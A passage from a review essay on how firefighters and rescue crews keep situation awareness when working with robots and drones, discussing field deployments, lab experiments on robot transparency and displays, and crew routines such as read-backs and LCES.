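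*Up from the Rubble*, which draws on nine realistic exercises and three disasters, reports that two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim than one working alone. If "nine times" compares probabilities, a lone operator succeeded in at most one search in nine, because a pair can't succeed more than 100% of the time. If it compares odds, a lone operator who succeeded a third of the time would correspond to a pair who succeeded 82% of the time. Either effect is large. The figure probably comes mainly from the exercises, where somebody knew that there was a victim to find.

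The same work concludes that the main bottleneck for rescue robots is building situation awareness rather than steering around obstacles. If so, better self-driving would help less than its makers hope, unless it also gave the crew more information about what the robot had found.

### One person and a fleet of robots

That advice calls for more people per robot, whereas much robotics research aims for more robots per person. Early competition results gave little support to the second aim. In *Rescuing Interfaces*, Yanco and Drury studied three years of a robot rescue contest and found that teams with several robots tended to run them one after another.

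In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, teams sent robots into tunnels, an underground station and caves to find objects such as backpacks, phones and heated mannequins that represented survivors. Only one person per team, the human supervisor, could see the robots' data and give them commands. A team scored a point when it identified an object correctly and reported its location to within five metres. In the final, the top two teams each scored 23 out of a possible 40.

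One person could get useful work out of several robots at once, largely because the supervisor didn't have to drive them. The robots mapped the tunnels and chose routes by themselves, often beyond radio range, and sent back what they had found when the link returned. The supervisor could concentrate on checking possible finds and redirecting a robot that was stuck.

This is limited evidence for a fire commander. The supervisors belonged to the teams that had developed the robots, so they knew the machines far better than a firefighter would after a short course. No crew was underground with the robots, and nobody had to decide whether a floor would hold. The score also measured what the supervisor and software found together, so it didn't show how much the supervisor understood. A supervisor could submit a correct location from the software's map without knowing how to reach it. And 17 of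 the 40 objects went unscored. In a building search, a crew would have to go in after them or leave them there.

### The World Trade Center and after

The first known search of a real collapse by robots was at the World Trade Center in September 2001. Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, counts eight call-outs between 11 and 21 September. The robots were used on only four of them and inspected eight voids in the rubble. People drove every robot remotely. The robots found many sets of remains but no survivors.

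Robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres into the pile, while a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres. They could enter gaps too small for a person or a dog, or still on fire, so rescuers saw places they could not otherwise have seen. But the view was often poor. Paper filled most of the voids, and robots sank into it. Something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run.

The two robot models used most were the size of a shoebox and attached to a cable. Neither could measure its own tilt, the distance it had travelled or the temperature around it. The operator had a colour picture, two-way sound and perhaps the length of cable let out, and had to infer the rest. In damaged buildings nearby, thick dust and mud from the sprinklers made it hard for operators to recognise what was in front of the robots, and one robot couldn't get all the way up a muddy staircase.

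Murphy's record also shows how little time teams had to understand what was in front of them. On one call-out, a crane had opened a network of three tunnels, and the team had 20 minutes before the cranes resumed work. At the small robots' top speed of 0.076 metres per second, going in and out of three 20-metre tunnels would take 26 minutes, even if the operator never stopped to look. The team sent a larger robot, rated at 0.5 metres per second, which could cover the same distance in four minutes, leaving the rest of the time to look. A rescuer could have crawled in, but getting permission for a safe entry would have taken more than 20 minutes.

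The surrounding organisation limited the robots as much as the rubble did. None of the rescue task forces knew about the technology, and many assumed the robots were the big machines that bomb squads use. Scientists gave task force specialists quick lessons in an evacuated building so that the specialists could take the robots into voids too dangerous for civilians. Crews spent whole 12-hour shifts waiting for permission to go onto the pile, and robot teams often had to leave it before they reached the void. A simulation that starts with the robot at the entrance to the void leaves out these problems.

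Murphy, who led one of the four robot teams, judges that the robots did all their tasks well, but nobody can check this from the recordings. The teams taped the video from the robots' cameras, though somebody recorded over two early runs. Police didn't allow filming of the surroundings, so there is generally no outside view to show when an operator was wrong about a robot's location. Nobody knows what the robots drove past in the eight voids, either.

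Murphy's centre went on to collect data at Hurricane Charley and the La Conchita mudslide, and NSF, the US science funding agency, credits her with an active role in more than 20 other disasters. She concluded that a drone takes three experts to operate, and even more people need its pictures. In *Professor Robin Murphy*, an interview in Uncrewed Systems, she explains that construction engineers, as well as the operator, need the robot's sensor feeds because freeing a survivor takes ten hours on average and they have to plan the work. Doctors need the information too, because a trapped person can die of shock or kidney failure when the weight comes off unless the right drugs are ready.

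An operator at a collapse who spots a survivor's arm and reports "victim found" has done the search job well. But an engineer may need to see the beam above the arm, which the operator had no reason to film. In that case, the team's awareness is still incomplete by Endsley's definition.

### Damaged churches in Italy

In Europe, robot researchers and fire services worked together for years before they took robots and drones to disaster sites. NIFTi, an EU-funded project, studied how people and robots cooperate in search and rescue. After the 2012 earthquakes in northern Italy, the national fire corps asked the project's researchers to help assess damage to historic buildings. For four days in July, the researchers worked beside firefighters in the closed-off centre of Mirandola with a ground robot and a drone.

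Its successor, TRADR, worked with fire services in Italy, Germany and the Netherlands, and focused on missions that last for days, in which each shift needs to know what the previous one learned. After the Amatrice earthquake in 2016, the Italian fire service asked TRADR for three-dimensional models of two partly collapsed churches. Operators drove two ground robots inside one of the churches without a direct view of either robot, and the robots worked together for part of the time. A robot's own camera can't show the robot itself, and a second robot partly solves this problem by showing the first from outside.

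Both buildings were damaged, and another shock could have brought down more masonry, but the researchers weren't racing to find survivors. The firefighters could study the models later and ask for another pass. The deployments are good evidence that fire services will request robots and can use the data they collect, but weak evidence about awareness, because the purpose was to document damage and nobody measured what the operators or firefighters knew during the work. People drove the ground robots at Amatrice by hand, even after years of research into robot autonomy.

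### Machines in service and on trial, 2025–2026

Fire services now buy or borrow robots in small numbers. The table covers four programmes that were running or under development in 2025 and 2026. No awareness scores appear to be public for crews working with any of them.

| Programme | Who controls the machine | Who receives its information | How autonomous it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Fire Department robots | A firefighter with a remote control | Mainly the operator | Low |
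| Hyundai robot, South Korea | Unclear; software helps with the driving | Crews outside, by live video | Maker claims self-driving |
| US Forest Service ground vehicles | Unsettled, still on trial | Crews that need the equipment moved | On trial |
| Caltech's mITRAR | Fire managers, if they adopt it | The people who direct the response | AI combines data and proposes a response |

The Los Angeles machines are the simplest. The department's first, which arrived in 2020, is a tracked vehicle with a water cannon that a firefighter steers remotely. In Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), Richard Diede explains that the department sees the robots' greatest value in keeping crews out of places they might not survive while still fighting the fire. The robots can reduce crews' exposure to danger whether or not they improve awareness. A crew outside a warehouse has less need to know that the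 roof is about to collapse than a crew under it.

However, firefighters inside a building feel the heat build, hear the structure creak and notice a floor that gives. If a robot takes their place, the commander gets only what its sensors pick up and its operator passes on. The department's reasoning is strongest where nobody would have gone in anyway, as in the shop's storeroom.

South Korea's more ambitious robot, built by Hyundai, has a six-wheeled chassis first intended for the military, thermal cameras, and a curtain of water that cools its body. Popular Science's *Autonomous firefighting robot can drive straight into a 1,000 degree blaze* reports that Hyundai has given two robots to fire stations, with two more to follow. Popular Science says the robot can work in environments above 1,000°F (about 540°C), while Fox News puts the limit at nearly 1,500°F (about 815°C), and neither outlet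 cites an independent test.

The press coverage also leaves unclear how autonomous the robot is. Popular Science explains the self-driving platform by saying that the robot can enter danger without a human on board, which is also true of a remote-controlled robot. Fox News describes a driving system that scans the terrain and helps guide the robot around hazards while sending live video to the firefighters outside. That could mean anything from collision warnings to a robot that picks its own route through a factory. The difference matters to a crew because, if software picks the route, the people watching the video need to know where the robot will go next, which the video doesn't show.

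Hyundai says it wants to send the robot in ahead of firefighters to attack the fire and map safe escape routes. Mapping is the riskier of the two tasks, because firefighters might trust their lives to a map that can go out of date within minutes. Fox News reports that crews have already used the robot at a factory fire in North Chungcheong Province, but doesn't say what they learned from it. The acting head of South Korea's fire agency said the robot will collect data from real operations and develop further.

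According to WAMC's *Fighting wildfires with robots and artificial intelligence*, the US Forest Service is testing unmanned ground vehicles that could carry equipment over steep ground where trees may fall on people. Federal agencies already use drones to map fires, find hot spots and light controlled burns, but WAMC says robots and AI-enabled drones are not yet ready for routine wildfire work. If a vehicle only hauls hose, the crew mainly needs to know where it is and whether it will stop for them. Such a vehicle also leaves people's attention free for the fire, provided nobody has to walk behind it and steer.

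Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) announces the only one of the four programmes that is about awareness from the start. Its developers call it a situational awareness platform, and it is meant to integrate data and quickly generate the best response to a wildfire. They are asking firefighting experts what it should do, which is sensible but doesn't test the platform. The two goals are also in tension. A system that combines data leaves the commander to work out what it means, but if it also proposes the response, it may take over that step, which is where the pooled experiments on automation found the greatest loss of awareness.

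*Firefighting Robots* (Baker, 2026), another trade press article, calls robots a new tool in the firefighter's toolbox. That is about right for the machines in Los Angeles, but whether it fits the Korean robot depends on how much of the driving the software actually does.

### What the field shows that a simulator can't

Burke and colleagues argue that field studies with rescue workers are the most valid setting for this research. Their strongest reason is that the participants are members of rescue task forces, who have to pass realistic exercises to get or keep their certification. A field observer also sees the whole job, including whether a robot fits in the bus, who asks for it and which tasks people find for it that its designers never planned. At the World Trade Center, much of the robots' work was looking for quicker places to dig, because finding a way into the basement mattered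 more than searching the rubble above it.

Field studies are realistic, but they have few participants and poor comparisons. A drill with five operators can reveal a difficulty but can't show how common it is, and nobody sent a matched crew into the same voids without a robot. In a simulator, a researcher can give one crew a live picture and another a frozen one, repeat the same collapse twenty times and pause to ask questions. Nobody could responsibly do that at a real fire. Simulators are also a safer way to study rare failures, because a real crew may work for years before a robot misleads it badly.

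A simulated search contains only the difficulties its designers thought to include. Before robots went into the World Trade Center, few researchers would have built a rubble pile full of loose paper. Effects measured in simulation may also be larger or smaller with real crews, who are tired, frightened and busy with other things.

In realistic exercises, the rubble and the crews are real, and the organisers know where they put the victims. These exercises are the easiest place to compare crews with and without a robot, and to check operators' statements against the scene. The Miami method did not include that check.

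AI that handles messages and data has the same gap between real use and measured awareness. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviewed 51 studies and called for rigorous evaluation in real conditions. One of its examples, AIDR, sorted social media posts with the help of human labellers during the response to an earthquake in Pakistan. It scored 80% on a standard measure of classification, which means it would rank a relevant post above an irrelevant one about four times in five. That is a respectable score, but it doesn't measure whether the relief workers who read the sorted posts understood the disaster better than those who didn't.

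## What should a machine report, and how should it be shown?

The robot's software at the shop recorded that the hot patch was growing while the operator and the commander both believed it had stopped. A better sensor would not have helped them, because the reading still had to reach somebody who could act on it, in a form that took a second or two to understand.

Reporting everything would not have helped either, because reading takes time. If the robot sends a 16-word message every ten seconds and the operator reads four words a second, he spends 24 seconds of every minute reading instead of watching the ceiling. Designers therefore have to choose what the machine reports, to whom and in what form, and they have a few small experiments to guide them.

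### What it is doing, why, and what it expects

The best-known proposal is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It applies Endsley's three levels to the machine. At level 1 the machine reports its status, its goals and what it is doing. At level 2 it reports the reasoning behind its actions, including the constraints it must work within. At level 3 it reports what it predicts will happen, how likely its plan is to work and how uncertain it is.

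Suppose the robot in the storeroom is about to retreat because its casing is too hot. These invented messages follow the model:

| Level | Message | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action | Driving back to the door | Understand why the picture is moving |
| 2. Reason | Casing close to its heat limit | Judge whether the retreat makes sense |
| 3. Expectation | Out in about 40 seconds if the route is clear, then no view of the ceiling | Warn the commander that he is about to lose the picture |

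The third message matters most to the commander and the crew upstairs, who don't need to know the temperature of the casing. The phrase "if the route is clear" expresses the uncertainty in five words.

Researchers draw the line between transparency and explanation in different places. Chen's model includes the reason for an action in transparency. Endsley separates the two by time. In her account, transparency helps people understand what a system is doing and is about to do, while an explanation gives the logic behind something it has already done and, over time, improves people's mental model of the system. Verhagen and colleagues separate them by content. They call a robot transparent when it discloses its beliefs and actions, and explainable when it also gives the causes.

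By these definitions, "driving back because the casing is hot" is transparency for Chen and an explanation for Verhagen. Endsley's classification depends partly on whether the operator receives the message in time to use it. Two experiments on "transparency" may therefore have tested quite different messages. Endsley's distinction seems the most useful for a fire crew, because they need the warning about the ceiling immediately but can wait until the debrief for a long account of why the robot chose its route.

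Verhagen and colleagues summarise earlier research on such disclosures as finding that operators perform better and trust a system more when it shares more of its reasoning, with no increase in workload. In those studies, however, the machine assisted a single operator, and nobody measured how well the whole team did.

### RescueBot

To fill that gap, Verhagen and colleagues built RescueBot, a software robot that searches for victims alongside a person. Most of the 72 participants came through university mailing lists and took part in an online meeting. Each steered a figure around an overhead map with nine areas and 28 people and pets. Eight of these were injured, and the pair had ten minutes to carry them to a drop zone in a set order. RescueBot navigated on its own, following fixed rules. The researchers made it slower than the person so that it wouldn't finish the task too easily.

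Every participant played two versions. In the low-interdependence version, the person and the robot had four victims each and separate drop zones, so they could almost ignore each other. In the high-interdependence version, they shared one drop zone and one order. RescueBot also couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from injured girls, so it had to ask for help.

Each participant worked with one of four robots:

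- The silent robot sent only its requests for help.
- The transparent robot also reported what it was doing, what it had found and what it had decided.
- The explainable robot added reasons, for instance that it was heading for an area because that was the closest one nobody had searched.
- The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once, and dropped its less important messages in the last five minutes.

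Verhagen and colleagues froze each round twice for a SAGAT test with eight questions, all about the robot, such as where it was, which areas it had searched and which victims it had found. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Robot | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

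People knew almost nothing about their robot partner when it was silent and the two had separate tasks. Nearly all the questions had five possible answers, so guessing every time would have given a score of about 20%. Scores more than doubled with any of the three communicating robots, and did not differ significantly among the three.

When the pair depended on each other, only the explainable robot did significantly better than the silent one, but the adaptive robot's average was just two points lower than the explainable robot's. The explainable and transparent robots did not differ significantly in either version. With 18 people per robot, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 12 points. The evidence that a robot should report something is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it should keep repeating its reasons.

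Scores rose with all four robots when interdependence was high. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a partner they need, which is plausible, but the questions also changed. The low-interdependence version included a question about what the robot would do next. The high-interdependence version replaced this with questions about which victims the robot couldn't carry and which it couldn't identify. Those facts never changed, and even the silent robot revealed them when it asked for help. If people went from guessing at two questions to getting both right, their score would rise by about 20 points, roughly half of the 38-point gain with the silent robot.

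The reasons also came with extra facts. The transparent robot reported that it was moving to an area, and the explainable one added that it was going there to pick up a particular victim. In Chen's model that purpose is a goal, which belongs at level 1. People who found a victim left the victim for the robot to carry more often with the explainable and adaptive robots than with the silent one, and Verhagen and colleagues suspect that this message made them more willing to do so.

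The extra messages didn't raise workload. But reading them was easy and safe in this game, because the chat window was beside the map, nothing on the map could hurt the player, and nobody had a radio to answer.

Verhagen and colleagues also estimated how strongly awareness was related to team performance, which they scored as the average of three percentages: victims rescued, victims rescued in the right order, and time left on the clock. After controlling for trust, workload, reliance and the number of messages people sent, each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.10 more points of performance when interdependence was low and 0.27 more when it was high.

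In the high version, the increase from the silent robot's 56% to the explainable robot's 71% would correspond to about four more points of performance (15 × 0.27). If all of that came from speed, the time component would have to improve by 12 points, or 72 seconds out of ten minutes, which would matter to somebody breathing smoke.

Still, this is a correlation, and attentive players may both know more and rescue faster. The robot's way of communicating had no significant effect on team performance by itself. The regression also appears to treat each person's two rounds as coming from different people, which makes its estimates look more certain than they are. Every question was about the robot, so a player could have answered them all correctly while knowing little about the rest of the map.

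### Which reasons are worth giving?

In a later experiment, reported in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) moved the task to a fire and compared kinds of explanation. Seventy-two people supervised simulated robots searching 14 offices. Some decisions were hard, such as whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim. The robot scored each decision for moral sensitivity and, depending on the score, either made it or passed it to the person.

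All the participants saw the situation, the options and the score. One group saw nothing more. Another also saw a chart of how much each factor, such as the temperature or the number of victims, added to the score. The last group also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People who saw the consequences took decisions back from the robot more often than the other two groups did. The overall effect was small (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.086), but with the more independent robot it grew as the choices became more sensitive. The chart of factors made little difference, probably because it explained how the software calculated the risk rather than what might happen in the fire. "The crew may reach the tenant, but the floor may fail first" gives a commander more to base a decision on than "collapse risk 0.8, of which temperature 0.3".

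This doesn't show that listing the consequences raised people's awareness. Verhagen used SAGAT questions but included the answers in a broader score for human control, which the explanations did not significantly change. The most frequent weakness in that score was people's understanding of the robot.

More worryingly, just 53% of participants in the same experiment noticed that one of their two robots passed 71% of the decisions to them and the other only 19%. They had received a message about every allocation, so accurate messages about individual decisions evidently don't show people what the machine usually does. A running count on the screen, such as "robot decided 12 of the last 15", might do that better, though this experiment didn't test one.

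### When the screen fills up

Verhagen then held discussions with firefighters and built TEAMS, an interface for driving a real robot. The firefighters most wanted a robot that could navigate more by itself, because driving by camera is hard in smoke. TEAMS proposes three destinations, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there. The screen shows the camera picture, a live map, a second map with the value the software gives each spot, and a chart of the factors behind the three best and three worst destinations. Operators can hide some of this.

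Four people without firefighting experience searched a mock building with TEAMS and with a joystick. They searched a median of 88% of the rooms and found 75% of the victims with the joystick, compared with 38% and 33% with TEAMS. They crashed less with TEAMS, a median of 0.5 times compared with three with the joystick. They liked that TEAMS helped with driving, but two of the four hardly used the chart, and the other two said the interface demanded focus because it held so much information.

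Another 26 people only watched screen recordings. They rated the operator's awareness lower with TEAMS (19.3 on the SART scale) than with the joystick (22.4), and the operator's workload higher. They were judging someone else's awareness from a sped-up video, so their scores mostly reflect how complicated the screen looked. A firefighting expert who saw the same videos preferred TEAMS but warned against making it too complicated. He suggested that one person should steer while another identifies objects, which fits the field finding that two operators find victims far more often than one.

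A test with four drivers is far too small to settle whether TEAMS helps. But the drivers neglected the chart that explained the robot's reasoning most fully, so even a full explanation may go unused. Explaining more can also slow the work down. In the recordings, mapping the same half of the building took about 70% longer with TEAMS than with the joystick.

### Drawing the robot onto the world

All these displays put the information on a screen, away from the place it describes. Augmented reality draws graphics over the wearer's view of the real surroundings, so in principle people can follow a robot without looking down. But wearers may focus on the graphics and miss what is in front of them, like the pilots who missed an aircraft on the runway.

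Qu and colleagues at Duke University tested this with 30 people in a cluttered room of about nine by seven metres. A barrier of tables and boxes down the middle hid each half of the room from the other. A four-legged robot went ahead and scanned tables to find the ones that needed human work. The participants followed and did a word puzzle at each of those tables.

Half of the participants saw the robot's information through a headset. A red ball floated above the robot, even when furniture hid the robot, and red arrows on the floor showed the next 4.5 metres of its route. A dashed blue line led to the next table, and a small map sat in the corner of the view. The other half had the same information on a phone map, so the comparison could separate the effect of augmented reality from the effect of receiving more information, which most earlier comparisons of this kind couldn't do.

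The researchers froze the task at three hazards: a remote-controlled car that shot across the participant's path, an obstacle at head height, and a person who wandered in looking at a phone. At each freeze, participants answered three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, one for each level of awareness.

Headset users perceived the robot better than phone users, but mainly on one question. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 headset users correctly said where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. Qu and colleagues report p = 0.02 for this difference, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.05. Headset users did not do significantly better on the other two perception questions. Qu and colleagues think one was too easy, and that people could hear the robot in the other because it was so close.

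Headset users were not reliably better at understanding what the robot's movements meant or predicting where it would go. The arrows on the floor apparently didn't help people answer which part of the room the robot would enter next. The two groups also did not differ significantly on any of the nine questions about the surroundings. With 15 people in each group, a modest difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

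Eye-tracking data, available for 28 participants, may explain why awareness of the surroundings didn't improve. The table shows how participants divided their fixation time between two categories. The rest went to neither category or couldn't be classified.

| Where people looked | Phone | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| The map (phone screen or corner of the view) | 65% | 35% |
| Graphics drawn over the room | None shown | 28% |
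| The room itself | 29% | 30% |

Headset users spent about 30 percentage points less of their looking time on the map than phone users did, but they spent nearly all of that time on the floating graphics. Although their heads were up, they looked at the room no more than phone users did. They may not have realised this, as they were slightly more confident that they would notice unexpected changes (3.0 against 2.5 on a five-point scale), although that difference was not quite significant. Their answers about the hazards were no better.

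Faster eye movements account for 0.14 of the headset's total effect of 0.43 at the first freeze, which doesn't support the paper's claim that they fully explain the benefit. The rest is a direct effect that was too uncertain to reach significance in such a small sample.

Qu and colleagues recommend using graphics attached to the real world more sparingly, perhaps as signs at a few turning points instead of a continuous line. They also hypothesize that practice would let people follow such guides with their peripheral vision. Six of the 15 headset users had never worn such a device before. The phone users also wore the headset, which narrows the field of view, so they may have seen less of the room than they would have without it.

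Fire crews could get a different result, which an experiment in a well-lit room can't predict. In thick smoke they can see little of the room, so a red ball that marks the robot through the smoke may distract them less and help them more. But the remaining cues, such as a glow under a door, are faint, and a bright graphic could easily hide them.

### Labels instead of readings

Software can also save attention by interpreting a reading before showing it, for example by turning a temperature of 280°C into "fire risk: high". Researchers call the result semantic information.

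In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested three extra indicators for people operating a wheeled robot in an outdoor mock disaster site. The indicators scored signs of human activity (such as scattered belongings), radiation, and noise in the robot's laser sensor, each from 0 to 1. Each person did one five-minute search with the indicators and one without. The robot followed a set route, but the operator could take over the driving at any time to explore. During the search, the operator also had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images, to imitate the other demands of an emergency.

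With the indicators, the 14 people in the analysis took over the driving sooner when the situation changed (p = 0.040). They also reported lower workload (p = 0.007) and more trust in their own awareness (p = 0.031). They did not find significantly more victims or do significantly better on the shape task.

It's hard to say how much of this comes from the meaning of the labels. A warning sound played whenever a score rose, and the researchers had advised participants to take over when the situation changed, so the sound alone could have produced the quicker reactions. The researchers ran 12 tests without correcting for the number of tests, and none of the three results would remain statistically significant after the usual correction. They also left out a participant who had "zero trust in any robot system" and never used the robot's self-driving mode. Nobody tested whether people's awareness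 had improved, and the label does harm if it raises people's trust in their awareness without improving the awareness itself.

The laser noise indicator is the most interesting of the three for a fire service because it describes the quality of the data rather than the scene. The frozen picture at the shop should have had a similar indicator.

First responders like labels. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 responders in eight countries, who rated semantic information 3.6 out of 5 for building awareness and 3.9 for helping to predict unforeseen emergencies. They wanted to know what kind of event it was, where the people and hazards were, how far away things were and which routes were open. Less experienced responders on the front line cared more about objects, positions and risks, while senior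 ones cared more about risks and the wider context, such as nearby medical centres. Risk is on both lists, so by Endsley and Jones's definition it is the item the two groups most need to share.

Nearly all responders in the survey wanted to see the information, as they do now, and 11 wanted vibration, compared with 4 who already have it. That makes sense for people whose eyes and radio are both busy, because vibration can alert them to an important message even though it can't explain the message.

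On average, respondents would trust labels that were about 75% accurate and find them useful at 68%. Neither figure is a good target for designers. If four of 100 rooms each hold a victim, software that labels every room "empty" is 96% accurate but finds no victims. One respondent gave a better answer than a percentage: any accuracy would do as long as the crew knows how reliable the information is. The respondents came from the researchers' professional contacts and most were well disposed to robots, so other crews may be harder to satisfy.

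### One number for risk

NASA's wildfire assistant summarized the risk to a mission in one number. In the simulator study *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four drones that were mapping a fire and the bulldozer lines around it. The assistant displayed this score on a scale from 0 to 100, in green, yellow or red, with a small graph of the last four minutes. A chat message announced each change, and pilots could type "why" to get the reason. At a score of 50, the assistant also recommended an action, such as landing all the drones, and preselected it on the screen.

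In some trials one drone's battery drained too fast, and in others the weather cut visibility for all four drones. The assistant made no significant difference to the pilots' performance, workload, trust or awareness. Their SART awareness scores were almost identical, at 27.25 with the assistant and 27.40 without it.

That doesn't prove the assistant is useless. The study had only ten pilots, and the researchers meant it as a trial of their methods. The pilots rated their workload as low in both conditions, so there was little for an assistant to relieve. SART is also a self-rating, so it would miss whatever the pilots failed to notice. The pilots showed signs of preferring the assistant, but as with other machines, that is weak evidence that it kept them better informed.

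A mission risk score doesn't show which risk is high. Dulchinos and colleagues defined mission risk as the risk of failing to finish without injury, without losing a drone, on time and with an acceptable workload. A score of 60 could therefore mean that a battery is low or that somebody may get hurt, and these call for different responses. An operator at a desk can type "why" to see the reasons. This is a sensible compromise between completeness and overload, because the reasons stay hidden until somebody wants them, but a firefighter wearing gloves on a smoky staircase can't type the question.

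### An assistant for the incident commander

The commander perhaps has the most to gain from such a system, since he has to combine everyone else's reports. Developers have begun to propose assistants for this job, such as Caltech's planned wildfire platform. No experiment described here tested a commander's awareness with and without such an assistant, so the points below about its design are inferred from the smaller studies.

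At the shop, an assistant might keep a short list on the commander's tablet in place of a running chat:

| Item | Source | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Hot patch under the corridor is growing | Robot's thermal camera | 5 seconds |
| Search crew is in the corridor | Radio | 70 seconds |
| Roof not checked since the drone's picture froze | Safety officer, by radio | 2 minutes |

The list is about the fire and the crew, and mentions the robot only as a source of information. This follows from the RescueBot and Duke results together, because people can learn a lot about a robot without learning more about their surroundings. The operator needs to know whether the robot is turning left, but the commander needs to know about the robot only when its condition changes what he can rely on, such as when it is about to leave the storeroom.

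The list also shows the growing patch next to the crew's position, which nobody at the shop had managed to do. It leaves the decision to pull the crew out to the commander, because people tend to lose awareness of the situation when software also chooses the action.

The source and age columns protect against a summary that is wrong or old. If the assistant shortens "roof not checked" to "roof checked", the commander can tap the line and hear what the safety officer said. But the columns add more to read, and a busy commander may ignore both, as two of the TEAMS drivers ignored their chart. The display could instead show the age only when it passes a limit, and then turn the whole line grey. The limit might be 30 seconds for the hot patch and an hour for a reported street closure.

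A commander could take an empty list to mean that nothing is wrong when the robot has lost its link. The assistant therefore has to show "no change" and "no data" differently, even though the "no data" message adds a line to the screen when the machine has nothing else to report.

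## Which roles, procedures and training keep people and machines informed of each other?

A grey line on the commander's tablet helps only if the people around him know how to respond to it. Fire services have routines for missing or doubtful information, most of which long predate robots. Crews that include a machine can build on these routines, but the machine can also weaken them without anyone noticing.

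### Routines that crews already have

*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2024) describes how crews assess a fire, starting with the dispatch message and continuing on arrival, while subordinates filter the information before it reaches the commander. At the shop, the arriving officer would in effect check the emergency call against the actual fire by looking at as many sides of the building as he could, seeing where the smoke was coming out and asking neighbours about the tenant.

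A drone could show the officer the roof and back wall sooner than he could walk there. Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, in *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, suggest using drones to confirm or add to callers' reports before a crew goes in. But the officer might skip the walk around the building because the aerial picture looks complete. He could then miss things a camera can't detect, such as the smell of gas or what a neighbour knows about the tenant having driven away.

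The receiver of a radio order repeats it back. This catches misheard orders and orders that never arrived, such as the commander's order to leave at the beginning of the shop example. Software could listen for the read-back and alert the commander if nobody has repeated an order within ten seconds, which requires no understanding of fire. A robot's read-back, however, shows only that its speech recognition worked. A reply stating the robot's next action, such as "moving the shield to the back stairs", would have revealed that it was guarding an empty stairwell.

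Roll calls reveal missing people. The commander or an aide calls each crew at intervals, and again after a collapse or an order to evacuate. The crew's leader answers with the number of people and usually their location. Electronic tags could make this check continuous, and a robot could also report its position and remaining battery. But a commander who sees every tag in the right place may stop calling. Tags show only their own location, so the commander would no longer know whether somebody can hear the radio and has counted the crew.

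Wildland crews use a checklist called LCES (lookouts, communications, escape routes and safety zones), which the US firefighter Paul Gleason proposed in 1991. The table lists possible contributions and failures, not trial results.

| Element | What it guards against | What a machine could add | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookouts | Changes in the fire that the crew can't see | A drone that sees heat through smoke | The battery runs out and nobody has posted a human lookout |
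| Communications | A warning that doesn't arrive | A drone that relays radio signals over a ridge | The lookout and the relay are the same drone |
| Escape routes | Being cut off | Walking times that software updates as the fire moves | The software assumes a pace that tired people can't keep |
| Safety zones | Having nowhere to survive | A map of clearings large enough for the expected flames | The map is old and the clearing has grown over |

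The four elements depend on each other. If a crew needs six minutes to walk to its safety zone and a warning takes one minute to reach everybody, the lookout must raise the alarm while the fire is still at least seven minutes from the escape route. That distance is 140 metres if the fire advances 20 metres a minute, and 420 metres if the wind triples its speed. Software could redraw this alarm line as the wind changes, which is tedious for a person. But a crew that relies on one drone as both lookout and radio relay would lose both the alarm line and the warning if the drone failed.

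### A person between the drone and the commander

Firefighters often preferred to get updates from a dedicated drone pilot rather than rely only on an autonomous drone, according to a position paper by Boonyard and colleagues. In an earlier study, *Firefighting with Drone Assistance*, Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 firefighting professionals in Thailand about their past use of drones, the problems in their work and how drones might help in future.

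One coordinator said the software's alerts can be ambiguous, so the team waits for the pilot to check them before acting. Others said they would feel more secure if a pilot interpreted the data and supplied context. In separate field trials, firefighters found light signals from a drone easy to read but said spoken messages added to the overload. One would rather have a call from a person than an automated message "that might omit crucial context".

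Two exercises that Li and colleagues ran with 67 Swiss firefighters give some independent support. Hidden operators flew drones that appeared to be autonomous, and a drone officer passed information to the commander. Information overload was a problem there too, and over-reliance on the drone was a concern. Because people were flying the drones, the exercises can show how crews react to a machine they believe is autonomous, but not how often real software would mislead them.

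All of this evidence is about preferences. Fifteen interviews in one country can't show how common the preference is, and neither group of researchers compared commanders' awareness with and without a relay. Firefighters may also prefer a pilot partly because they are used to that arrangement.

Relaying alerts through a drone officer can save the commander time. Suppose the drone's software raises 20 alerts in ten minutes, four of which matter, and the commander needs eight seconds to deal with each alert. If all 20 reach him directly, he spends 160 seconds on them, more than a quarter of his time. If a drone officer passes on only the four that matter, he spends 32 seconds.

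The officer's own checking takes time, though. At 15 seconds each, 20 alerts take up half of the ten minutes. If five arrive together, the officer finishes checking the fifth after 75 seconds and then has to find a gap on the radio. Such bursts are most likely when the fire is changing fast, which is also when delays do the most harm.

The officer is also a single point of failure. In the drone trial at the shop, the pilot's 30-second delay held up everybody else. A second person helps. London Fire Brigade assigns each drone at least a pilot and a camera operator, who can talk to the commander while the pilot flies. When possible, a third person helps with the setup and watches for hazards.

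A better compromise may be to send most alerts through the officer, but send a very small set, such as smoke through the roof above a crew, to the officer and the commander at once. If the officer misses one such alert in ten and the commander one in five, both would miss only one in 50 if their lapses were independent. Their lapses won't be entirely independent, because the same burst of radio traffic can distract them both.

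### Passing control back and forth

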